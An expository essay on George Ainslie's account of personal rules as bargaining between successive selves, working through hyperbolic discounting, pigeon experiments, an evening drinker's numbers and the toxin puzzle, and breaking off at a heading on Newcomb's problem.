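# Personal rules as bargains with one's future self, and why one lapse can break them

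## Why people make rules for themselves: discounting and changing preferences

A personal rule is a commitment to make the same choice in every case of a certain kind, enforced only by the person who made it. "I don't drink on weeknights" is a personal rule, and so is "no second helpings". The American psychiatrist George Ainslie has studied since the 1970s why people need such rules and what sustains them. He starts from the claim that people prefer the better of two rewards while both are far off, switch to the poorer one when it is close, and regret the switch afterwards. People who know this about themselves have to take into account their future selves, who share their long-term interest but will each want to make an exception. Ainslie calls the relation between these successive selves intertemporal bargaining. On his account, one exception can do much more harm than spoiling an evening,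 because later selves take it as a sign that more exceptions will follow.

### Two ways to discount the future

Most people would rather have a good thing now than the same good thing next month. Discounting is this marking-down of a reward for its delay, and a discount curve shows how much of the value is left after each length of wait. Economists traditionally assume an exponential curve:

V = A e^(−kD)

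Here V is what the reward is worth now, A is what it will be worth when it arrives, D is the delay, and k is the discount rate, which sets how fast value falls as the delay grows (e is the constant 2.718). Each extra day takes away the same fraction of whatever value is left. The psychologist James Mazur proposed a different formula in 1987:

V = A / (1 + kD)

The letters mean the same things, but value now falls roughly in inverse proportion to the delay. This is called hyperbolic discounting. With k = 1 per day, a reward is worth half its full value if it is one day away, a third if it is two days away, and a tenth if it is nine days away. The 1 in the denominator keeps the value at A, rather than infinity, when there is no delay. The first day of delay reduces the value by half, while the tenth reduces the remaining value by only an eleventh.

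Suppose a drinker with k = 1 per day is choosing between a drink tonight, worth 5 to him in arbitrary units, and a clear day, worth 8, that comes one day later. The drink is the smaller-sooner reward and the clear day is the larger-later one. When the drink is available, it is worth 5 and the clear day is worth 8/2, or 4, so he drinks. Five days earlier, the drink was worth 5/6, or 0.83, and the clear day 8/7, or 1.14, so he would have chosen to abstain. The two values are equal when 5/(1 + t) = 8/(2 + t), where t is the number of days until the drink, which gives two thirds of a day, or 16 hours. If he usually drinks at eight in the evening, his preference switches while he is asleep, at four that morning.

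The table compares his valuations with those of an exponential discounter for whom a one-day delay also halves the value (k = 0.69 per day).

| Time before the drink | Drink, hyperbolic | Clear day, hyperbolic | Drink, exponential | Clear day, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 1 day | 2.50 | 2.67 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 16 hours | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.15 | 2.52 |
| 6 hours | 4.00 | 3.56 | 4.20 | 3.36 |
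| None | 5.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |

On the exponential curve, the drink is worth more than the clear day at every distance, always by a ratio of 5 to 4. A more patient exponential discounter, with k below 0.47 per day, would prefer the clear day at every distance. Both men can trust themselves to carry out a plan, even a plan to get drunk, so neither has much need for a rule. The hyperbolic discounter plans one thing and then does another, even though he has learned nothing new in between. But he too would keep to his plan if the later reward were large enough. If the clear day were worth more than 10, half its value would still exceed the drink's at the moment of choice.

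The novelist John Cheever described the cycle in his journals. He woke at three in the morning full of guilt and disgusted by drink, and at noon he reached for the whiskey bottle. Scott-Kakures discusses the passage in a review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* and doubts that crossing discount curves capture what philosophers usually mean by weakness of will. Philosophers usually have in mind someone who judges, even as he reaches for the bottle, that he would do better not to, whereas the curves describe a man who wants one thing in the morning and another at noon. Ainslie answers that the drinker's belief in a better option is itself a weak personal rule, which is failing at that moment. Scott-Kakures finds this answer remarkable but wishes Ainslie had developed it further.

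### The pigeon experiments

The hyperbola came out of experiments with pigeons. In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein let pigeons peck at two keys that delivered food at different rates, and found that they divided their pecks roughly in proportion to how often each key delivered food. This became known as the matching law. Later experiments extended it to delay, and found that the birds favoured each source in inverse proportion to the wait. Ainslie saw that if the same rule held for a single choice between two rewards, the value of each reward would trace a hyperbola as its delay changed, and two hyperbolas of different heights can cross.

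Mazur found a way to tell exponential and hyperbolic discounting apart. He had pigeons choose between a reward at a fixed delay and another whose delay he adjusted until the bird was indifferent between them. Setting the two rewards' values equal in either formula gives the adjusted delay. If the adjusted reward is twice as large as the fixed one, adding 10 seconds to the fixed delay should lengthen the adjusted delay by 10 seconds under exponential discounting and by 20 under hyperbolic discounting. Mazur concluded that the hyperbola described the pigeons' choices better.

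Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, tested the switch in preference with six pigeons over 11 months. One key gave 2 seconds of access to food after a delay, and the other gave 4 seconds of access after the same delay plus 4 seconds. When the shared delay was a hundredth of a second, all six birds preferred the small reward. As the experimenters raised it, in some cases straight to 12 seconds, all six switched to the large reward, although nothing else had changed. When the delay shrank again, four birds returned to the small reward on almost every trial, but two kept waiting for the large one, which the discount curve alone doesn't explain. The birds' switching points also fell anywhere between 0.01 and 8 seconds, so the experiment is better evidence for the reversal than for any exact formula.

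An animal whose preference will change has a reason to restrict its later choices in advance, if it can learn how. Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, choice and self-control*, offered pigeons 2 seconds of grain at once or 4 seconds of grain after a 4-second wait, and the birds invariably took the small reward. The experimenters then added a decision some seconds earlier, in which the pigeon could choose either to face that same choice later or to be offered only the large delayed reward. When the later choice was a short time away, the birds kept it open and then took the small reward, but when it was a long time away, they chose the option that offered only the large one.

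In *Impulse control in pigeons*, Ainslie (1974) gave pigeons a separate way to commit themselves to waiting for a larger reward. A bird that pecked a key got a little food immediately, and a bird that held off got more food later. Most of the birds pecked on over 95 per cent of trials. Ainslie then added a key of another colour at an earlier moment, and pecking it kept the tempting option from appearing. Three of the ten pigeons pecked it consistently, and so forced themselves to wait. Idle pecking is an unlikely explanation, given the control conditions that Ainslie (1992) describes in *Picoeconomics*. The birds left the early key alone when it had no effect, when pecking it was the only way to get the small reward, and when it became available only just before the choice. Other experimenters found that rats will commit themselves to a small early electric shock to avoid a larger later one,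 and do so more often the further off the early shock is. Ainslie concludes that forestalling one's own change of preference does not require higher mental faculties.

Pigeons also put off work, even when they have to do more of it later. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* describes an experiment by Mazur in which pigeons could make 5 pecks after 6 seconds or a larger number after 20 seconds. They chose the later option even when it required up to 30 pecks.

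### How well the curve fits people

People's answers about money also imply discount rates that fall as the delay grows. The economist Richard Thaler reported in 1981 that his subjects valued $15 now the same as $30 in three months, $60 in a year or $100 in three years. These answers imply yearly discount rates of 277, 139 and 63 per cent. An exponential discounter would have used the same rate for all three delays. In a demonstration by Ainslie, quoted by Scott-Kakures, more than half of a roomful of people usually say they would prefer a $100 cheque they can cash today to a $200 cheque they can cash in three years. When both dates are six years later, virtually everyone picks the $200. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per year, the $100 and $200 cheques are worth 100 and 50 in the first case, and about 14 and 20 in the second.

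These answers are about imaginary cheques, and closer curve fitting gives more mixed results. In *Reduced Sensitivity to Sooner Reward During Intertemporal Decision-Making Following Insula Damage*, which compared people with damage to one region of the brain with other groups, the hyperbola fitted the choices better than the exponential in every group. But when Hofmeyr and colleagues, and later Harrison and colleagues, analysed adults individually, the exponential better fitted the money choices of about half of them. The hyperbola isn't always the better fit for animals either. In *Ventral striatum supports Methylphenidate therapeutic effects on impulsive choices*, three monkeys chose between a small immediate drink and larger delayed ones. The exponential fitted better in 85 per cent of cases, though the margin was small and both curves fitted most sessions closely. Because the small reward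 always came at once, the task didn't test how the monkeys would choose if both rewards were moved further into the future, where the two curves' predictions differ.

Ainslie argues that adults who choose consistently presumably discounted hyperbolically as children and have since learned to compensate. Hyperbolic choice in children and many animals lends this some support. But the argument also conveniently lets him count these adults as successes of self-control rather than as evidence against hyperbolic discounting. It needs independent evidence that people do compensate, and that they do so in the ways he describes.

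Arousal pushes people towards sooner rewards, but it cannot fully explain the reversals, as some other researchers believe it does. In their account, an appetite flares up when its object is near, and for a while the person wants nothing else. But some of Ainslie's subjects preferred $50 in three months to $100 in nine, yet did not prefer $50 in twelve months to $100 in eighteen, and a sum three months away does not arouse an appetite. This finding is also hard to reconcile with the quasi-hyperbolic model, a simplification popular with economists in which only immediate rewards get special weight.

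A third possible explanation is habit, meaning a response that a cue triggers regardless of what its result is worth. Wang and Monterosso (2025), in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, grant that automatic responses play a part in smoking, overeating and late-night scrolling, but doubt that they explain why such habits are so hard to break. A driver who heads for her old office by mistake turns round as soon as she notices, whereas a relapsing smoker on the way to buy cigarettes knows where he is going. Smokers also respond to outcomes, since more of them stay off cigarettes throughout treatment when they receive a small daily payment or prize for confirmed abstinence. Wang and Monterosso suggest imagining a heroin habit with its timing reversed, so that the shame and isolation come at once and the high only the next day. They think such a habit would obviously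 be easier to break, which seems right.

Much of Ainslie's theory of rules does not depend on Mazur's exact equation. It does require that preferences switch as a reward draws near and that distant rewards keep some of their value. The second condition matters when a person weighs a whole series of choices together (bundling).

### Resisting a temptation one can see coming

A person who expects his preference to change for the worse can act before it does. Ainslie describes three ways of doing this before discussing rules.

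The most visible way to guard against a change in preference is an outside constraint. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Dieters keep fattening food out of the house, leave money with a friend who will give it away if they overeat, or in extreme cases have their jaws wired. The economist Alfred Marshall noticed that poor families who could not resist alcohol kept at home paid a shopkeeper dearly to store it and sell it to them a little at a time. Such devices depend on what the surroundings offer, and they tend to work only while they last. Contracts with fines, for example, helped smokers while the contracts were in force. People also find ways round these constraints. In an example from Scott-Kakures, a man who has told all his friends he has given up cigarettes may start taking long solitary drives in the country, where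 he can smoke unseen.

He can also divert his attention and avoid finding out whether the temptation is available. But he may need that information for other purposes, and the method can fail at the start. If he already suspects there is a bottle in the cupboard, the suspicion may be enough to change his preference, and then he will look.

The remaining method is to manage emotion. Anger, fear and sexual arousal intensify themselves up to a point, so they are easier to stop early than late. Dating manuals used to advise teenagers to avoid foreplay for this reason. One can also summon a contrary feeling. In the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments, where children could have a less preferred treat at once or a preferred one if they waited, some of the older children told themselves that the marshmallows were mouldy. Children waited longer when they looked at pictures of the treat than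 when they looked at irrelevant pictures. This suggests to Ainslie that the successful children waited more by cooling their appetite than by keeping the food out of mind. The drawback of this method is that it sacrifices any pleasure that depends on the emotion, and someone who always stifles desire early may lose the capacity to enjoy it.

A personal rule uses none of this apparatus. A man who does not drink on weeknights has not locked up the bottle or left a deposit with a friend. At eight in the evening he can see the whiskey, and he wants it. If he breaks the rule, perhaps nobody else will ever know, and the only person who could hold him to it is himself, at the hour when he wants the drink. Even if he still prefers a sober life to a drunken one, at that moment he most wants, as Scott-Kakures points out, to have this drink and then abstain on every later occasion. He can tell himself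 "just this once" every evening, and each time it will be the option he likes best. Yet people do keep such rules, some for decades, so an exception must put more at stake than one sober day.

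## An evening drinker's rule, worked in numbers

The drinker in the 5-against-8 example gives in because he compares one drink with one clear day. But he will face the same choice at eight tomorrow, and again the evening after. Ainslie's explanation of personal rules begins with bundling these choices. If the drinker weighs enough evenings at once, his preference changes, even with the bottle in front of him.

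### Adding up the nights

Tonight's drink is worth 5 to him, tomorrow's 5/2, the next 5/3, and so on. Each clear day comes a day later than the drink it replaces, so the clear days are worth 8/2, 8/3, 8/4, and so on. The table lists these values and their totals, again using Mazur's formula with k = 1 per day.

| Night | Drink | Clear day | All drinks so far | All clear days so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
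| Tonight | 5.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 2nd | 2.50 | 2.67 | 7.50 | 6.67 |
| 3rd | 1.67 | 2.00 | 9.17 | 8.67 |
| 4th | 1.25 | 1.60 | 10.42 | 10.27 |
| 5th | 1.00 | 1.33 | 11.42 | 11.60 |
| 10th | 0.50 | 0.73 | 14.64 | 16.16 |

The drink is worth more than the clear day only tonight. On every later night the clear day is worth slightly more, and over five nights these small gains outweigh tonight's loss. Over four nights, drinking is worth 10.42 and abstaining 10.27, so he would still rather drink. Over five, abstaining is worth more, by 11.60 to 11.42, and over ten the totals are 16.16 and 14.64. His preference changes because he is choosing for more nights at once, while his willpower and the values of the drink and the clear day stay the same.

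The change comes from the shape of the hyperbola, on which an extra day's wait reduces a reward's value much less when the reward is already far off. Being close therefore adds a lot to the drink's value, but only on the evening itself.

Under exponential discounting, adding up nights does not change which option the man prefers. Suppose each day of delay leaves 0.6 of a reward's value. The clear day is then worth 4.8 and the drink 5. Tomorrow's pair is worth 2.88 and 3, and the ratio is the same for every later pair. Over ten nights, the clear days total 11.93 and the drinks 12.42, so he still prefers the drinks.

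Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, makes the same point with rewards of 10 units each, spaced 10 units of time apart. He sets both curves so that the first reward, 10 time units away, is worth 1 now. Four such rewards are together worth 1.111 on the exponential curve and 2.15 on the hyperbola. Extending the series to ten rewards adds almost nothing to the exponential total but raises the hyperbolic total to 3.08, which keeps growing as the series gets longer.

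Ainslie also claims that the economists' quasi-hyperbolic model predicts bundling so weakly that it almost contradicts it. Whether that is true depends on how steeply a person discounts from day to day. Suppose the drinker multiplies every delayed reward by 0.6, then takes off only 5 per cent for each day of delay. Choosing for tonight alone, he prefers the drink by 5 to 4.56, but choosing for just two nights together, he prefers the clear days by 8.89 to 7.85. Ainslie replies, as he does about adults who choose consistently, that people have to learn such mild daily discounting. He may be right, but then bundling cannot decide between the two models unless one also knows how steep the daily discounting is. In experiments described in a later section, students and rats were more patient when they chose for several occasions at once.

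The psychologist Howard Rachlin, who ran the pigeon commitment experiment with Green, instead thinks that a pattern of sober days comes to have a value of its own, much as a symphony is worth more than the sum of its notes, and that a recovering addict avoids a lapse because it would spoil the pattern. Ainslie (2006), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, doubts that this motive is strong enough, since most people who have learned to resist a temptation would not say that it has become distasteful. With hyperbolic curves the extra motive is unnecessary, because the summed rewards alone can favour the sober series.

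### "Just this once"

The drinker could also drink tonight and abstain on the other nine nights. Tonight's drink is worth 5 and the nine later clear days are worth 12.16, so this plan is worth 17.16, which is 1 more than never drinking. That gap is the difference between drinking tonight (5) and abstaining tonight (4), so it stays the same whether the series runs for ten nights or a thousand.

Ainslie calls this the "obvious hitch" in choosing by whole categories. If the drinker makes his one exception every evening, he will drink on all ten nights. Each time he believes he is choosing a series worth 17.16, but he is getting one worth 14.64, which is less than if he had abstained every night.

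The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, who analysed procrastination as a game between a person's successive selves, expected people to behave this way. In their model, someone who foresees that his preferences will change can only act beforehand, by making sure he never faces the tempting choice. Asking himself "If not now, when?" may not be enough, because a man who wants a drink usually has an answer ready, such as next week, when work will be quieter.

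Still, drinking "just this once" is worth 17.16 only if he abstains on the other nine nights. He needs some reason to believe he will, and most of the evidence comes from his own behaviour.

### Tonight's choice as a precedent

The drinker can predict whether he will abstain next week, but he can't guarantee it now. One of the best clues is what he does tonight, with the same whiskey in front of him and the same excuses available. If he treats tonight's choice as evidence of how he will choose on later nights, it becomes a precedent, and his expectation of a sober week depends on it. In *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction* (2013), Ainslie writes that a person will find abstaining worth the effort if, and only if, he thinks it necessary for keeping up a credible pattern of abstinence.

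Simple algebra shows how much must depend on tonight's choice. The calculation is an illustration based on Mazur's formula, and Ainslie does not state his theory in terms of these probabilities.

Let p be the chance that the drinker will abstain on each later night if he abstains tonight, and let q be the chance if he drinks tonight. To keep things simple, p and q are the same for all nine later nights. Those nights are worth 12.16 to him if he abstains on all of them and 9.64 if he drinks on all of them. The difference, before rounding, is 2.51. If he abstains with probability p, he can expect 9.64 + 2.51p from them. His two options tonight are therefore worth:

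Abstain: 4 + 9.64 + 2.51p

Drink: 5 + 9.64 + 2.51q

The 9.64 appears on both sides and drops out. Abstaining is worth more when 2.51(p − q) is greater than 1, and so when

p − q > 1/2.51, or about 0.40.

Drinking gains him 1 unit tonight. To outweigh that, abstaining has to raise his chance of a sober night later on by about 40 percentage points.

Only the gap between p and q matters, so confidence alone won't protect him. A man who is 90 per cent sure of staying sober later if he abstains tonight, and 60 per cent sure if he drinks, will drink, because the gap is only 30 points. A less confident man, with chances of 60 and 10 per cent, will abstain because his gap is 50 points.

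The gap he needs also depends on how far ahead he looks. If only five nights are at stake, it has to exceed 0.85, but with thirty, 0.19 is enough. With four nights no gap is wide enough, because even certain sobriety after abstaining and certain drinking after a lapse would not make up for tonight's loss. This favours rules that cover a long future, such as "I don't drink", over rules for the coming week. But it is harder to believe that one evening's choice changes the odds for a whole month.

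The drinker can also argue that tonight doesn't count. If it is his birthday, he may think that drinking would lower his chance of later sobriety only from 0.9 to 0.8. Drinking is then worth 16.66 and abstaining 15.91. He may be right, and then the drink would do little harm to his rule. But he can make the same argument on New Year's Eve, then on a friend's birthday, and then on Saturdays. How well he resists such arguments depends partly on whether his rule has a bright line, such as the one between some drinking and none. A later section covers bright lines.

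In *Recursive Self-Prediction*, Ainslie argues that seeing a choice as a test case recruits the extra motivation that people experience as willpower. The psychologists Mark Muraven and Roy Baumeister had proposed instead that the will works like a muscle, which tires with use and grows stronger with exercise. In their experiments, people who had just worked at an unattractive task did worse at another task that required self-control. But Muraven later found that merely expecting an unattractive task had the same effect, which is evidence against literal exhaustion. Ainslie also asks why one person's will should be much stronger against cigarettes than against food. His own account can explain the difference, because the same person can have good reason to trust his rule about smoking and little reason to trust his rule about eating.

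### How one lapse can undo a rule

When the drinker predicts that he will drink next week, he has less reason to abstain tonight, and if he then drinks, he has more reason to expect to drink next week. This is recursive self-prediction, in which a person predicts his future choices from his present one and the prediction changes the present choice. In Ainslie's example of a buffet lunch, most people take food according to how hungry they are. A dieter also considers whether the helping looks like a lapse, and expecting to lapse may make him hungrier.

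Suppose the drinker has kept his rule for some months, p is 0.9 and q is 0.3. The gap of 0.6 is well above the threshold of 0.40. Abstaining is worth 15.91 and drinking 15.40, so he abstains. Then he goes to a wedding, where a drink is worth 6 to him instead of 5. Drinking is now worth 16.40, and he gives in. The next evening he is at home with his ordinary whiskey, which is again worth 5. But he remembers the wedding, and his expectations have fallen, say to 0.5 if he abstains and 0.2 if he drinks.

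| Evening | p | q | Gap | Value of abstaining | Value of drinking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the wedding | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 15.91 | 15.40 | Abstains |
| The wedding | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 15.91 | 16.40 | Drinks |
| The evening after | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 14.90 | 15.15 | Drinks |
| A further evening | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 14.40 | 14.90 | Drinks |

On the evening after the wedding he faces a temptation that he had resisted for months, and this time he gives in. Drinking at the wedding lost him one clear day and also lowered his confidence in the rule. Abstaining now would still get him the same clear day, but it would do less for his prospects of staying sober. Drinking again lowers his confidence further. Once p is below 0.40, the rule cannot hold whatever q is, because the gap between p and q cannot be larger than p.

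Under the theory, a lapse can break a rule in this way but doesn't have to. The fall from 0.9 to 0.5 in the example is an assumption. If the drinker had thought of the wedding as a freak event and p had fallen only to 0.85, with q still at 0.3, the gap would have been 0.55 and he would have abstained the next evening. The lapse might even have frightened him into being stricter. If he had decided that drinking again would end the rule, p might have been 0.8 and q only 0.1, and the gap of 0.7 would have been wider than before the wedding.

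Ainslie describes a recovering alcoholic who notices that she is putting off some unrelated task and takes this as a sign that her will is weaker than she thought. She may become more rigid to prove her strength, or her expectations of herself may keep falling until they no longer deter her from drinking. He compares the will to a chaotic system, in the technical sense that a small or merely symbolic choice can shift much larger motives. The comparison is plausible, but he gives no way to predict how a particular person will respond, so his theory can fit either outcome afterwards.

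Appetite can speed up the collapse. Ainslie thinks that cravings arise where there is some chance of satisfying them, and compares them to a pet that begs wherever its owners have fed it even occasionally. If the drinker's lapse brings on a craving the next evening that raises the value of the drink from 5 to 6, abstaining has to make up for a loss of 2 units instead of 1, and the gap he needs doubles to about 0.80. Even his old expectations of 0.9 and 0.3, which differ by 0.6, would not be enough. Drinking also makes the craving more likely to return.

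A person whose rules have collapsed many times may run out of rules he can believe in, which Ainslie calls a kind of bankruptcy. He thinks Alcoholics Anonymous and similar groups are sensible to advise members to resolve to stay sober one day at a time, because a member who no longer trusts a grand promise may still trust a small one. By the arithmetic here, such a person will probably also need other help at the start. When p is below 0.40, nothing he expects of himself outweighs an ordinary drink, so he needs something else to get him through the first evenings, such as company or having no alcohol in the house.

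### A prisoner's dilemma between successive selves

Ainslie compares the drinker's position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the basic game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So two players who care only about their own points will both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

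Repeated play can change this, because a player who defects now may earn less in later rounds. The harshest opponent follows a strategy called grim trigger, cooperating until the other player defects and then always defecting. Against him, steady cooperation earns 3 points a round, while a defection earns 5 once and then at most 1 a round. If c is the chance that another round will follow, cooperating earns 3/(1 − c) on average and defecting earns 5 + c/(1 − c). These are equal when c is one half, so cooperating earns more only if another round is more likely than not. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people knowingly play against robots that used this strategy, and varied the chance of another round. Some cooperated for a while and then defected, perhaps hoping to do so just before the game ended.

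The players in the drinker's case are his selves on successive evenings, who cooperate by abstaining and defect by drinking. Tonight's self prefers ten sober nights, worth 16.16, to ten nights of drinking, worth 14.64. He would most like to drink tonight and have the later selves abstain, which is worth 17.16. Tomorrow's self will want the same exception, which is why Ainslie speaks of bargaining between the selves.

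The comparison fails in one respect, because Tuesday's drinker can do nothing to Monday's, who is already in the past. The philosopher Michael Bratman has objected that later selves therefore cannot retaliate, and Ainslie agrees that they can't do so literally. But if Monday's self drinks, Tuesday's self has less reason to expect a sober future, so he has less to lose by drinking too. He doesn't drink to punish Monday's self, but Monday's self can foresee that he may drink, and the prospect deters him much as a threat of punishment would.

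Ainslie demonstrated the idea at a conference in Germany in 2003 by asking the audience to imagine a game show. He would go along the rows and have each person say "cooperate" or "defect". A player who defected would get one euro. If she cooperated, everyone in the room, including her, would get ten cents. He would stop at some unpredictable point after at least twenty people had played, and each person was to care only about her own winnings. If twenty people play, each ends up with two euros if all cooperate and one euro if all defect.

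Someone who cooperates in this game gives up 90 cents. She comes out ahead only if her example leads more than nine later players to cooperate who would otherwise have defected. With twenty players still to come, she has to raise each one's chance of cooperating by more than 0.45, a condition of the same kind as the drinker's 0.40. A later player has no reason to punish her for defecting, since she won't have another turn. But he will see what others have done and adjust his expectations, so each choice tends to encourage more of the same. Later players are less likely to treat a defection as a precedent if the defector is unusual, such as the only child in a room of adults, just as a dieter may discount what he ate on Thanksgiving.

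The game leaves out hyperbolic discounting, because the ten cents are worth practically the same whenever they arrive. It is also hard to run as an experiment. When Ainslie, John Monterosso and Pamela Toppi Mullen tried it for real money with a roomful of recovering addicts, social pressure influenced the players more than the payments did. A man drinking alone doesn't face that pressure, so the analogy clarifies the logic but doesn't show that people reason this way about themselves.

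Ainslie has remarked that personal rules continually "take their own pulse", meaning that a person who relies on a rule keeps checking whether it is still working, and that what he finds affects whether it goes on working. The same man, with the same whiskey and the same clear days ahead, may therefore settle into sobriety or into nightly drinking, and either pattern will confirm his expectations. Ainslie accepts that, on this theory, knowing the rewards a person faces is not enough to predict his choice. He thinks economists have been reluctant to adopt the theory for this reason, since they want incentives to determine a single outcome. The theory is also hard to test, because p and q are expectations that a person may never put into words. According to Ainslie, people asked directly about their willpower seldom report treating their choices as test cases, and he relies on thought experiments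 to reveal that they do.

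## Two thought experiments: the smoker told her future and the toxin drinker

In *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?*, Ainslie (2007) describes asking people who were trying to break a bad habit whether backsliding today would make it harder to hold out tomorrow. They said no almost as often as yes. He doubts that those who said no were right. A thought experiment may reveal what direct questions miss, because it changes one feature of a familiar situation and lets people notice whether their reaction changes too.

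The philosopher Daniel Dennett warned that many thought experiments are "intuition pumps", which win the reader's agreement by imagining a world cruder than the real one. Ainslie tries to avoid this by staying close to ordinary experience and by separating people's reaction to a case from his explanation of it. The cases bear on two questions about his theory: whether a present choice affects later ones or only indicates what they will be, and whether it is rational to let that connection influence the present choice.

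### The smoker and the angel

John Monterosso, who helped Ainslie run the cooperation game with recovering addicts, devised the simplest case. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. An angel tells her that, whatever she does now, she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow on. Refusing the cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, whatever she does now, the cigarette seems harmless. Ainslie has asked lecture audiences whether the smoker has any incentive to refuse it in either version, and they answer with an emphatic no.

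The same is true of the evening drinker. Abstaining tonight was worth it to him only if it raised his chance of sobriety on each later night by about 0.40, and once the angel has told him his future, his choice tonight no longer changes that chance. If he is certain to drink on the nine later nights, drinking tonight is worth 14.64 and abstaining 13.64. If he is certain to stay sober on all of them, the values are 17.16 and 16.16. Drinking is better by 1 unit in both cases, and it would also be better if the angel foretold five sober nights out of nine.

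Ainslie takes the audiences' answer as evidence against the idea that a present choice need not be connected to the motives for later ones. People feel released when they imagine the future as settled, and he asks what they could feel released from, if not the need to avoid setting themselves a bad example.

Another possible answer is that a cigarette today might make tomorrow's harder to refuse by reviving the craving for nicotine, even if the smoker drew no conclusion about herself. The angel's guarantee removes that danger as well. Ainslie and Monterosso, in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, infer from the story that today's choice must matter as a precedent, because it cannot physically affect later choices. But the story doesn't separate the effect of the precedent from the effect of the craving. To separate them, the angel would have to promise only that this cigarette will leave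 no craving, and say nothing about what the smoker will do tomorrow. If she still felt she had something to lose, her worry would be about the precedent. Many people who have given up smoking would probably still hesitate, but that is a guess.

We also can't tell from the story whether today's cigarette would cause later smoking or merely be a sign of it, because once the angel has told the smoker her future, the cigarette is neither a cause nor a sign.

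### The toxin puzzle

The smoker's case is about whether to keep a resolution. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, asks whether a person can form an intention that he will later have no reason to carry out. A billionaire offers a man a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but cause no lasting harm. The man will get a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check his intention. He does not have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will reach his account hours earlier, and he is free to change his mind once he has it.

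By tomorrow afternoon, when he is supposed to drink the toxin, he will either have the million or not, and drinking can only make him ill. This makes the money harder to win than it first looks. If he knows at midnight that he will back out, he doesn't intend to drink, and at most he intends to intend it. The contract also forbids hypnosis and outside reasons to drink, such as arranging that, if he doesn't drink, a hitman will kill him or his fortune will go to the political party he likes least.

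Kavka concludes that intentions depend on reasons for acting, much as beliefs depend on evidence. The prize gives the man a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, so he can't form the intention at will, any more than he could believe something because someone paid him to. Kavka mentions in passing that promising himself to drink it might help if the man were one of "those strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from such a promise, but Kavka stipulates that he isn't.

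Ainslie thinks such people are not strange at all. He replaces the brain scanner with a more realistic test. A mediocre film actor has to play a man who is about to be sent down a toboggan run. A stuntman can do the run, but the actor has to look frightened in the scene before it, and he can't fake fear. The run does terrify him, so if he signs up to do it himself, he will play the scene well and keep the part. But he knows he can back out once the cameras stop, and knowing this may spoil his performance.

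Audiences find both versions uncomfortable. Most people say at first that the man has no reason to drink once he has been paid. When Ainslie points out that, if so, the man could never have intended to drink, they get noisy and look for loopholes. Ainslie concludes that the usual picture of intention is incomplete. He suggests that a person can back an intention with a pledge, and that the only pledge available is the credibility of his future resolutions. If he backs out now, he will have less reason to believe himself the next time he resolves to do something hard. The actor may find that staking his word about toboggan runs is not enough, and that he must also stake his belief that he can face fears in general.

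Suppose the toxin drinker values avoiding the illness at 10 units. Tomorrow afternoon, drinking will be worthwhile only if backing out would reduce the value of the resolutions he expects to keep later by more than 10 units. The million doesn't affect this comparison, because by then the payment is already settled. Raising the prize to a billion would make him want the intention more, but it wouldn't make him more likely to drink.

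Whether backing out would damage his credibility depends on how he sees it. He might regard it as a broken promise that casts doubt on his other resolutions, or as a sensible refusal to make himself ill for nothing, which has no bearing on whether he can stay off whiskey. Ainslie accepts that a later self might treat the episode as a precedent or as a special case. If at midnight the man expects to treat it as a special case, he has staked nothing and faces Kavka's puzzle again. An exponential discounter, who doesn't need resolutions against temptation, would have little credibility to stake. On Ainslie's account, he may therefore be less able to win the million than someone who struggles with temptation.

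Ainslie also reports that audiences who hear his solution soon accept it and stop being puzzled, and he counts this in its favour. This is weak support, because people may welcome any tidy answer to a question that has made them uncomfortable.

### The pianist and the wine

The philosopher Michael Bratman doubts that a precedent can give a person a reason to act. His example is a pianist who plays in a club every night and has dinner beforehand with a friend who offers him good wine. Wine spoils his playing. In the morning he prefers to refuse it and play well, but at dinner he prefers to drink it, and after the performance he regrets having drunk it.

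Bratman objects that later selves cannot punish earlier ones, and Ainslie replies that the prospect of further lapses deters much as a threat would. Both points apply to the pianist too.

Bratman's other worry is harder to answer, and Scott-Kakures thinks it is still pressing. On Tuesday the pianist might think that he refused the same wine yesterday, so he will refuse it today. He seems to be predicting his own behaviour from his record, as an observer might, when he ought to be deciding what to do. The philosopher Arthur Pap held that nobody can do both at once, because deciding implies not yet knowing what one will do.

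Ainslie and Monterosso answer that, for a hyperbolic discounter, prediction is part of making a decision. Their answer is more convincing if one distinguishes Tuesday's choice from later ones. On Tuesday the pianist has to estimate what he will do from Wednesday onwards if he drinks that night, and what he will do if he refuses. He doesn't have to predict Tuesday's choice. He can make it using those estimates, just as he might decide whether to invite a guest after estimating how the guest will behave.

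He still needs a reason to think that Wednesday's choice will follow Tuesday's, given that the wine and his tastes will be the same whatever he does. Perhaps he doesn't fully know how strong his will is and learns about it from his lapses, a possibility that the model in the next section develops. Otherwise the connection may rest only on his expecting it. If he expects one glass to lead to many, that expectation will tend to come true, but so would the expectation that one glass won't affect his later choices. Bratman can fairly ask why it is rational to hold one expectation rather than the other, and bargaining between selves doesn't by itself answer the question.

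### Newcomb's problem

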